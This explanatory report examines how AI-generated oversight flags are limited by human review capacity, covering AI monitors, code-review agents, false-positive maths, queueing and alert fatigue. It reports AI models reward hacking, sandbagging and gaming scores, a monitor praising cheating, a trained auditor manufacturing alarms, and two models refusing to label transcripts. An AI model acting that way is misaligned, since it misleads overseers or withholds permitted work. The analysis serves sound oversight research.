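# Human attention as the limit on AI-generated oversight: how many flags people can read, trust and act on

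## How AI-generated flags reach a person

Automated oversight of AI uses software, often another AI model, to check what AI systems do and report suspected problems to people. Companies run such checks on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), on chatbots' factual claims, and on computer code, much of which AI now writes. A report that something may be wrong is called a flag or, in code review, usually a finding. Machines can raise flags faster than people can read, check and act on them, so human attention often limits how much this oversight achieves. Research on this limit comes from AI monitoring, AI code review, and older work on alarms in medicine, security and aviation.

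### The path of a flag

An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a one-line change to a service already in use. It looked like the sort of change that colleagues approve at a glance. The company's code-review agent, an AI system that comments on proposed changes to software, marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step that checks who is logging in. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the fault was fixed before the change joined the main code, and that the engineer said afterwards they would not have caught it alone. This example comes from a product announcement, so it was selected to show the tool working well.

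That flag passed through five stages. First, a system raised it, using several AI agents that search each change in parallel, each for a different class of fault. Second, a filter kept it. According to Anthropic's product documentation, the system tests candidate findings against what the code actually does, then removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Third, the flag waited in a queue, in this case as a comment on the proposed change, until somebody opened the page. Fourth, a person read it, and fifth, that person acted on it.

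A real problem gets fixed only if its flag passes all five stages, so the chances multiply. Suppose each stage lets through 90 per cent of the real problems that reach it. Then 59 per cent (0.9 to the fifth power) get fixed. If people get to only a fifth of the queue, 13 per cent get fixed, and a perfect detector at the first stage would raise that to only 15 per cent. These numbers are hypothetical, but losses at all five stages are documented.

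The first stage failed in 2026, when Anthropic searched transcripts of its models' runs for cybersecurity incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, so it raised no flag for an incident from January, which came to light only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

Filters also miss some cases. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a filter for the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask before it does anything outside. A second AI model now answers most of those requests in place of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission. The filter approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer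 route in four of those cases, and the other three reached the user. On artificial test cases of overeager behaviour, such as transferring data without being asked, the filter denied 90.3 per cent, and the rest would have gone ahead without a person seeing them.

The queue is where the numbers get large. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of security vulnerabilities that its models find in open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone may read and reuse. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

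| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every row is a subset of the one above it, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed total also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decline to fix, and patches always lag behind reports. Even so, outside firms had reviewed only about one in six candidates. Anthropic names human triage, the work of checking and sorting findings, as the limiting step. Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had identified people's capacity to triage, report and patch as the bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked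 the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to write fixes.

Losses are harder to see at the reading stage, because the record looks the same whether a reviewer skimmed a flag or studied it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if people review every agent action in the same depth, their work grows in proportion to the number of actions, until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams loosen the rules about what needs review. The last stage can fail even when all the others have worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced an alert on 27 June 2026 to agents moving through a network and decided that the test did not need to stop, weeks before a breach of the AI company Hugging Face became public.

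### Three sources of flags and their readers

An AI monitor is a model that reads another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags suspect cases. OpenAI's filter for Codex is one example. Its few unresolved denials go to the user, who has to decide on the spot in the middle of other work. Claude's second pass through Anthropic's transcripts did a similar job for the company's own investigators after the fact.

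An AI critic points out faults in one output to help a person judge it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) built an assistant that breaks a chatbot's sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each and rates them. The people who read its output were paid raters from the recruitment site Prolific, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

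Code-review agents mostly write for the person who wrote the change, who knows the code and will have to keep working with it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's agent reviews every proposed change inside the company and, as of October 2025, also reviewed more than 100,000 external changes a day.

The effort needed to check a flag depends partly on who reads it. An author can often quickly check a comment on code they have just written. A hired rater starts with no context, and a volunteer maintainer may receive a report about a file that nobody has touched in years.

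### Measuring flags

Suppose ten of 100 proposed code changes contain a real fault. A code-review agent raises at most one flag on each change, and the team has time to examine nine flags properly.

| What happened | Real fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag read, code changed | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Flag read, nothing changed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Flag never read | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| No flag | 2 | 86 | 88 |
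| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the problem is present, here 10 in 100. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The agent raised 12 flags and eight were correct, so its precision is 67 per cent. Recall is the share of real problems that get a flag, here eight of 10, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that get a flag, here four of 90, or about 4 per cent. An agent can therefore have a low false-positive rate but mediocre precision, and its precision falls further as real problems become rarer.

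Those four measures describe the cases and the detector, and two more describe the people. Review capacity is the number of flags that a person or team can examine properly in a given time, which is nine in this example. The action rate is the share of flags after which somebody changes something, whether or not the flag was correct. Here it is six of 12, or 50 per cent. The team presumably cares most about the top left cell, which shows that it dealt with five of the ten real faults, although the agent had found eight.

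The action rate is unreliable even as a rough measure of precision, because it counts changes made in response to wrong flags as well as correct ones, but companies often have little else to go on. If the team had made its six changes in response to two correct flags and all four wrong ones, precision would still be 67 per cent and the action rate still 50 per cent, but the team would have dealt with two real faults instead of five.

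Real deployments show the same gap between measures. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the agent's comments, while more than 80 per cent of reactions to comments were positive. Neither figure measures precision, because an author may agree with a comment but put the work off, and people who react may differ from those who do not. The action rate was also lower on changes written entirely by Codex (46 per cent) than on human ones (53 per cent), but these rates alone don't show whether the comments were worse or the authors were less inclined to act on them.

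Correct flags are easy to dismiss. In a talk under the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of digging that it was right. Someone with less time would have dismissed the comment. People can also trust flags too much. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the assistant's verdicts and confidence, the raters relied on them too heavily, including when the verdicts were wrong. Anthropic's announcement that engineers mark fewer than 1 per cent of its agent's findings as incorrect is open to the same doubt, because an engineer who leaves a finding unmarked may not have checked it.

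Sources also label their measures differently. The Anthropic dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2 per cent, meaning the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. In statistics, that share is called precision, and "true positive rate" normally means recall. Since the company sends the more severe findings first, the rate for the rest of the queue could be different.

### Attention as the scarce good

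The economist Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in 1971, in an essay on how to design organisations for a world rich in information (central passages reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2015). He compared information to rabbits. Whether a neighbourhood has too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is for them to eat, and information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it. Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so attention has to be rationed among everything that competes for it.

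Simon's essay makes two other points that apply directly to flags. He argued that the recipient bears most of the burden of information, and he urged friends to include their reading time when working out what a newspaper cost them. A sender who ignores that burden will send too much. He also proposed a test for any new computer or department, which is that it reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

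OpenAI's filter for Codex easily passes Simon's test, with 720 requests going in and three coming out. Code-review agents are less clear-cut. Anthropic reports that its agent finds something in 84 per cent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 issues on average. If the human reviewer still reads the whole change, those issues add to the reading and save attention only later, when there are fewer bugs to hunt down. If the reviewer reads less because the agent has already looked, the agent saves attention, but anyone else is less likely to catch the faults it misses. Trębacz and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance a serious risk. Simon's test measures the attention saved but not the faults that closer reading would have found.

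### Scalable oversight, throughput and delay

Scalable oversight is the attempt to use AI to extend human judgement. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues note, "scalable" can also refer to covering very many inputs. In the narrower sense, the aim is for people to supervise systems that outperform them. For software, Trębacz describes the goal as making people's ability to verify code grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

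The DeepMind experiment suggests what success might look like. The AI model judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences correctly 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the model 60.5 per cent. When the researchers sent only those 280 sentences, about 15 per cent of the total, to people and let the model decide the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. It rose to 91.3 per cent when the raters also saw the evidence the model had collected. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they scored.

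One view within AI safety is that human overseers will struggle most often with AI actions they could understand given enough time. Much writing on scalable oversight instead imagines actions too subtle for any human to understand. Suppose an agent adds a feature to a large program. A competent engineer could work out whether the change hides a vulnerability by reading the agent's full record, studying the surrounding code and rerunning the tests, but that might take a day. An organisation with thousands of such changes has to limit the human time spent on each, and it will miss any fault too subtle to find within that limit. The useful role for AI help is then to reduce the time a person needs to make a sound judgement.

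On this view, oversight can fall short because people cannot make enough judgements of the required quality (throughput) or because their judgements arrive too late (delay). Delay also leaves agents idle while they wait for permission, and people find ways to avoid the wait. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which allows nearly anything a program can do.

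Review also depends on skill, which may decline as volume rises. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce material faster than users can meaningfully review it, and that long use of these systems weakens the abilities that review requires. Their position paper draws on studies of automation in many fields but does not measure how fast those abilities decline in people who read flags. If they are right, a team that seems adequate at first loses capacity as it works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers can become overloaded without anyone noticing, long before they miss a particular failure.

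For a single comment, Trębacz and colleagues offer a rule for deciding whether to show it. The expected value is:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves three hours, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. If two in three comments identify real bugs, the average comment saves a little over an hour. If one in five does, the average comment loses about 40 minutes.

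The rule evaluates each comment as if it were the only one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption and compares two automated guards, one that passes five actions a day to its human reviewer and one that passes 500. In the paper's model, the second guard does worse because the routine cases use up attention that the dangerous one needed, though most people take the second guard to be safer. The result doesn't come from observing people at work, so how far it holds in practice depends on how real reviewers respond to volume, error and repetition. The practical question is when one more flag raises the chance that somebody deals with a real problem, and when it lowers that chance.

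## Why rare misbehaviour produces mostly false alarms

Another flag is worth reading only if it has a fair chance of being right. When misbehaviour is rare, that chance can be tiny even for a good AI monitor, because nearly every run it checks is harmless and it can flag any of those runs by mistake. Security researchers found this problem decades ago in software that watches computer networks for attacks, and the same calculation applies to AI agents.

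### From base rate to precision

Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N runs, pN are bad, and the monitor flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N runs are harmless, and the monitor flags f(1 − p)N of those. The number of runs cancels out of the precision:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a bad run gets a flag into the chance that a flagged run is bad. People easily confuse the two, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

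The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the rule to network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that caught every attack could wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits such systems more than their ability to spot attacks does.

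Suppose a company runs AI agents a million times and one run in 10,000 is bad. Its monitor has a recall of 98 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The monitor flags 98 of the 100 bad runs, but it also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 98 of the 50,093 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.2 per cent. At ten minutes a flag, reading them all takes about 8,350 hours, which is roughly five years of full-time work for one person, or 85 hours for each bad run caught.

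Better recall would hardly change this, since even perfect recall would add only two correct flags. The false-positive rate matters far more. Cutting it from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, a factor of 500, would make half the flags correct, because rp would then equal f(1 − p). The monitor would raise 98 correct flags and about as many false ones, and one person could read them all in a week.

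The base rate matters just as much, and it varies widely with the setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives three measurements from tests of AI models on hacking exercises. The US standards institute NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs, and another study found it in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. When Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 tasks and audited every record, 37.1 per cent of successes involved cheating. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of all logs and the other two are shares of successes. The table applies the same hypothetical monitor to each rate.

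| Base rate | Correct flags per million runs | False flags per million runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (worked example) | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.3% (NIST) | 2,940 | 49,850 | 6% |
| 3.4% (other study) | 33,320 | 48,300 | 41% |
| 37.1% (Kouremetis) | 363,580 | 31,450 | 92% |

So a monitor can do very well on a test full of cheating, yet produce nearly useless flags on ordinary work. As agents cheat less, a larger share of its flags will be wrong. Kouremetis found that stern instructions cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, which would lower this monitor's precision from 91 to 65 per cent. Cheating may be falling more widely too. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

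### AI auditors on human-labelled transcripts

Researchers do use the 5 per cent rate in the worked example. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published 10,919 transcripts (records of agent runs) from software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and judged 1,014 harmless. The labels mainly cover reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the way a task is set or marked instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

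When METR tested AI monitors on the reviewed transcripts, it set the false-positive rate at 5 per cent because that was roughly what its staff could check during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of reward hacking and 78 per cent of sandbagging. An evaluation of 2,000 runs would produce at most 100 false alarms, or about 17 hours of reading, which a small team can manage. A million runs at the same rate would produce the five years of work described above.

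A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) used these transcripts in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* to ask whether AI auditors, their name for AI monitors, would cope with agents spread across the whole economy. They started with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The agents involved had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). METR's team had to use AI for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000, and warned that the AI might have made errors that nobody caught.

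Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second set of transcripts, which recorded risky actions that agents had taken for real users. They tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Every monitor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3, asked to build a system that solves programming problems, rewrote the scoring function so that every answer would pass.

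These catch rates probably overstate the auditors' ability. METR found only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. It produced most of the sandbagging examples by telling a model to underperform, then having another model remove mentions of the instruction from the first model's reasoning. A model that sandbagged of its own accord might hide it better. Monitors can also miss obvious cheating. In one of METR's transcripts, an agent told to make a program faster instead altered the clock, so that the scorer saw a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

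Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. A news summary of their study, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This second-hand figure is far lower than the 510 false alarms per catch in the worked example, but such ratios don't carry over from one setting to another. With 98 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 3 per cent of runs would have to be bad to produce a ratio of three to two.

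From this Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that an estimate can correct for errors without anyone finding out which flags are wrong. If q is the share of all runs that the auditor flags, then q = rp + f(1 − p), and rearranging gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

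If the auditor flags 8 per cent of runs, with the same recall and false-positive rate as before, we can estimate without reading 80,000 transcripts that about 3.2 per cent of runs are bad.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the true false-positive rate in that example were 4 or 6 per cent, the answer would be 4.3 or 2.2 per cent, which is still a useful range. But the method fails when misbehaviour is very rare. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the auditor would flag 5.009 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent if there were no misbehaviour, and nobody knows a false-positive rate precisely enough to detect that difference. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds for fairly common misbehaviour, such as cheating on tests, but much less well for the rare, serious kind.

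METR's collection could not confirm a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent either. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,014 harmless transcripts that people checked, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent. Confirming 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. METR has another 8,229 transcripts that it presumes harmless, but it estimates that 6 per cent of those labels are wrong, which is 600 times the rate to be confirmed.

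### What OpenAI's alert count can and cannot show

OpenAI's figures on its own monitor suggest that very low alert rates are possible in practice. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI said in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the company's internal coding agents' sessions, including their reasoning, within 30 minutes of completion and gives each suspicious case a category and severity level. In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which were sent to people to investigate. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

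A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. At ten minutes each, they take little more than an hour a day to read, though a security investigation can take far longer. Even if there were only 10 million runs and all 1,000 alerts were wrong, the false-positive rate at this severity level would be 0.01 per cent, the rate that the worked example needed for half its flags to be right. The severity threshold presumably explains much of this low rate, since cases that the monitor rates below moderate aren't counted.

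A small number of alerts can come from a monitor that catches nearly every bad run or from one that misses nearly all of them. A monitor that never flagged anything would have no false alarms, but it would miss every bad run. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts and 600 are correct. If there were 700 bad runs, it caught 86 per cent of them. If there were 6,000, it caught 10 per cent. Investigators would see the same 1,000 alerts in both cases, because missed runs don't produce alerts.

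OpenAI's one piece of evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is not a fair test, because employees report the bad runs they notice rather than a random sample, and conspicuous misbehaviour is likely to be easier for a monitor to find too. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use.

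One way to measure a monitor's recall, the share of misbehaviour it catches, is to test it on runs already known to be bad. When OpenAI evaluated a newer monitoring system for long-running agents, it replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Because the total number of bad actions is known, a replay like this can measure recall, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already found.

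### Honest failure mistaken for cheating

In theory, a company could cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent by using several monitors and showing people only the runs that all of them flag. If three monitors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless runs and catch 98 per cent of bad ones, together they would wrongly flag about 0.0125 per cent of harmless runs and still catch 94 per cent of bad ones. These figures hold only if the monitors' mistakes are independent. If the monitors tend to flag the same harmless runs, adding a second or third removes far fewer false alarms.

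Honest failures are a likely source of false alarms. An agent that tries a task, fails and reports success leaves a record much like that of an agent that cheated. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, argues that these failures are far more common than cheating, so a monitor that treats every gap between score and real progress as manipulation will flood its reviewers with false alarms.

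To test this, Kezendirane built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. Its score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. An agent can cheat by dropping difficult orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. Each run is labelled by replaying its actions and checking for either trick, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the transcript. Sixty runs of a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures.

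The same small model did badly as a monitor. Under one prompt it caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Under a different prompt it flagged no honest failures but caught only four attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was much better at the task itself, caught nine attempts under that second prompt and flagged one honest failure.

Suppose a batch of runs contains 10 attempts to cheat and 300 honest failures. At the rates Kezendirane measured, the small monitor with its first prompt would flag about nine attempts and 171 failures. Gemini would flag about six attempts and nine failures. Reviewers could read Gemini's 15 flags in an afternoon, but Gemini would miss four of the ten attempts.

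The evidence that more capable monitors are less likely to confuse honest failure with cheating is promising but limited. Gemini was tested on only 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures, so its true false-alarm rate on honest failures could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 per cent. The two models also differ in more than capability. In a larger batch of 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes, the small monitor flagged the failures only modestly more often than the successes, so many of its false alarms had little to do with failure.

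Gemini's restraint in flagging also led it to miss misbehaviour. Kezendirane scripted runs with a trick that none of the prompts named, in which the agent added easy orders to its list to raise the share it completed. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it, either in the first five runs or in 25 more. The small monitor, given the full record, flagged all 25 later runs and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A reviewer who checked those explanations might well have dismissed correct flags.

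False-positive rates also varied widely in *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models the same instructions and the same cut-off for raising a flag. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of clean responses, and GPT-5 Nano 35.3 per cent. Even 2.2 per cent is over 200 times the rate required in the worked example. Four of the better detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on transcripts of agents using tools, including METR's, than on other material, and they caught a smaller share of the cheating there. Quan and colleagues caution that they cannot say why, because these transcripts differ from the rest in length, subject and much else.

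Training can make false alarms worse if it rewards a monitor for finding bad behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for alarming results, it learned to manufacture them. To keep false positives low, they had to include target models with nothing to hide, which made up half the training cases in the best version. In ordinary use, far more than half the cases would be harmless, so a low error rate in training may still mean many false alarms.

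### Why delay climbs near full capacity

False alarms also hold up the correct flags queued among them. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, flags arrive at random, λ an hour on average, and one person reviews them in order, μ an hour on average, with review times that also vary at random. A new flag finds, on average, L others waiting or under review. It has to wait for those and then for its own review, so its average time from arrival to decision is W = (L + 1)/μ. Over a long period, the average number of flags in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, a result known as Little's law, so L = λW. Putting the two together gives

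W = 1/(μ − λ)

The delay depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, and it shoots up as that gap closes. For a reviewer who handles six flags an hour, it looks like this:

| Share of capacity in use | Flags arriving per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 4.8 | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 5.4 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 95% | 5.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
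| 99% | 5.94 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's workload from 90 to 99 per cent of capacity takes about one extra flag every two hours and makes the average delay ten times longer. Reviewers cannot save unused time from quiet hours for busy ones, so the backlog from a burst of flags has to wait for spare capacity later, and at 99 per cent there is almost none. Several reviewers sharing one queue can work closer to capacity before delays become serious, but their delays also rise steeply as they approach it. Delays are longer still when flags arrive in clusters, for example because one faulty agent repeats the same mistake.

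When flags arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the backlog grows. Suppose the million runs in the worked example took place every month, and each reviewer had 160 hours a month for reading. A team of 50 would have 8,000 of the 8,350 hours required, so it would fall behind by about 2,100 flags a month, of which on average four would be correct.

Cutting false alarms shortens the wait for correct flags by more than the saving in reading time suggests. If a single reviewer is working at 90 per cent of capacity and nearly all the flags are false, halving the false-positive rate roughly halves the number of flags arriving and cuts the average time to a decision from 100 minutes to about 18. This calculation assumes that the reviewer works at the same pace and with the same care however many false alarms arrive, which people often fail to do.

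## How people respond to many and repeated alerts

A reviewer who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row may spend less time on the next flag, or ignore it. The usual name for this is alert fatigue, a decline in response as alerts become more numerous or repetitive. The term covers at least four effects. Overload occurs when more alerts arrive than people have time to consider. Habituation is a weaker response to an alert a person has seen many times, even if it has always been accurate. Learned distrust comes from experience of false alarms. People also tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when they have enough time and trust the system.

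These effects need different remedies. Adding reviewers would relieve overload, for example, but wouldn't make anyone trust a system that is usually wrong. The main studies come from medicine, aviation, computer security and laboratory tasks, not from research on AI flags.

### Volume and repetition in primary care

Earlier research found that clinicians override between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts from their computer systems. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined why, using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine or test a diabetic patient's cholesterol. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19 per cent of them.

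The researchers measured volume as the average number of reminders a clinician received per visit, and repetition as the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, typically about a quarter. After adjustment for the other factors in the study, acceptance was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats. These are relative falls, so an acceptance rate of 20 per cent would drop to 14 per cent with one more reminder per visit, or to 18 per cent with five points more repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no clear difference to acceptance.

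A 30 per cent fall in acceptance is steep enough that adding reminders could reduce the total number accepted. The table below starts from 20 per cent acceptance at three reminders per visit, close to the typical clinician in the study, and applies the same proportional change for each reminder added or removed.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
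| 1 | 41% | 41 |
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |

On these figures, a fourth reminder would gain 14 acceptances per 100 visits but lose 18 among the other three.

This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the fall, which the study cannot establish because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not experimentally add reminders. Ignoring reminders could also partly explain the higher numbers, because an ignored reminder may come back at the patient's next visit, adding to both the volume and the repeats. Differences between clinicians' patients can also make such comparisons misleading. The researchers suspect that these differences explain why clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders rather than fewer.

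The researchers also could not tell which dismissals were mistakes. A clinician is right to dismiss a vaccine reminder if the patient has already had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts judged whether clinicians had been right to override drug warnings. The only factor associated with wrong overrides in that study was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

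After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode its repeats for the same patient 88 per cent of the time, and for drug warnings the figure was 99.9 per cent. The timing of the reminders may have contributed, since most appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at that moment, because they had opened the record to do something else.

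Response to new reminders showed little sign of declining over the months. Of six new reminders, only one, for flu vaccination of older patients, showed an early peak and then a drop, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated by then. Six reminders are too few to establish whether response usually declines, and in an earlier randomised study, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The evidence on alert volume is also mixed. An influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

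### Warnings that always look the same

An experiment with phone warnings provides stronger evidence of habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to download and rank three apps from an online store every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data, and they had been told that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

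The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day, roughly a third of them for risky apps. For 55 students the warning always had the same design, while for the other 47 its colours, symbols and animations kept changing. Both groups rejected 87 per cent of risky apps at the start. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55 per cent with the fixed design and 76 per cent with the changing one.

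Five warnings a day are too few to overload anyone, and the risky permissions were plainly listed. Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, but that was equally true for both groups. The 21-point gap between the groups at the end is therefore good evidence that people heed a warning less when it looks familiar. Students who saw the changing design still showed an 11-point fall, which could have come from boredom or from the lack of consequences. Students heeded warnings more after a day's rest, but not enough to prevent the overall decline.

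Vance and colleagues also showed warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. As the warnings repeated, activity fell in brain areas that process images, and people's eyes rested on fewer points in each warning. This suggests that people stop looking at the warnings carefully, rather than reading each one and deciding to ignore it.

Ancker's new reminders showed no such decline, possibly because clinicians were already used to the format from more than 90 other reminders in the same system. *The Fog of Warnings*, based on two field experiments and a brain-scanning study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications can spread to security warnings that resemble them. Giving the warnings a different look, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the effect.

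### Alarms that are often wrong

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied distrust of alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true, depending on the condition. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 per cent answered nearly all or nearly none.

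People who match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true will miss many true alarms if they can't tell them from false ones. If a share q of N alarms is true, a person who answers the same share at random will answer q²N true alarms on average. With 100 alarms, that person answers about 56 of the 75 true ones at 75 per cent reliability, but only about six of the 25 at 25 per cent. In the earlier example of an AI monitor with 0.2 per cent precision, a reviewer who behaved this way would read about 98 of the 50,093 flags and probably find none of the 98 correct ones.

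If people cannot tell alarms apart, it is better to answer all of them or none, depending on the effort of checking and the harm of missing a real problem. With the values in the earlier code-review example, checking every comment is better when more than 37.5 per cent are correct, and checking none is better when fewer are. Answering only some makes sense when people can tell which alarms are more likely to be correct, as reviewers of real flags often can.

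*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of patient monitoring, covered 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, earlier experience had left staff so worn out and distrustful that they deliberately disabled or avoided alarms.

### Security analysts and their backlog

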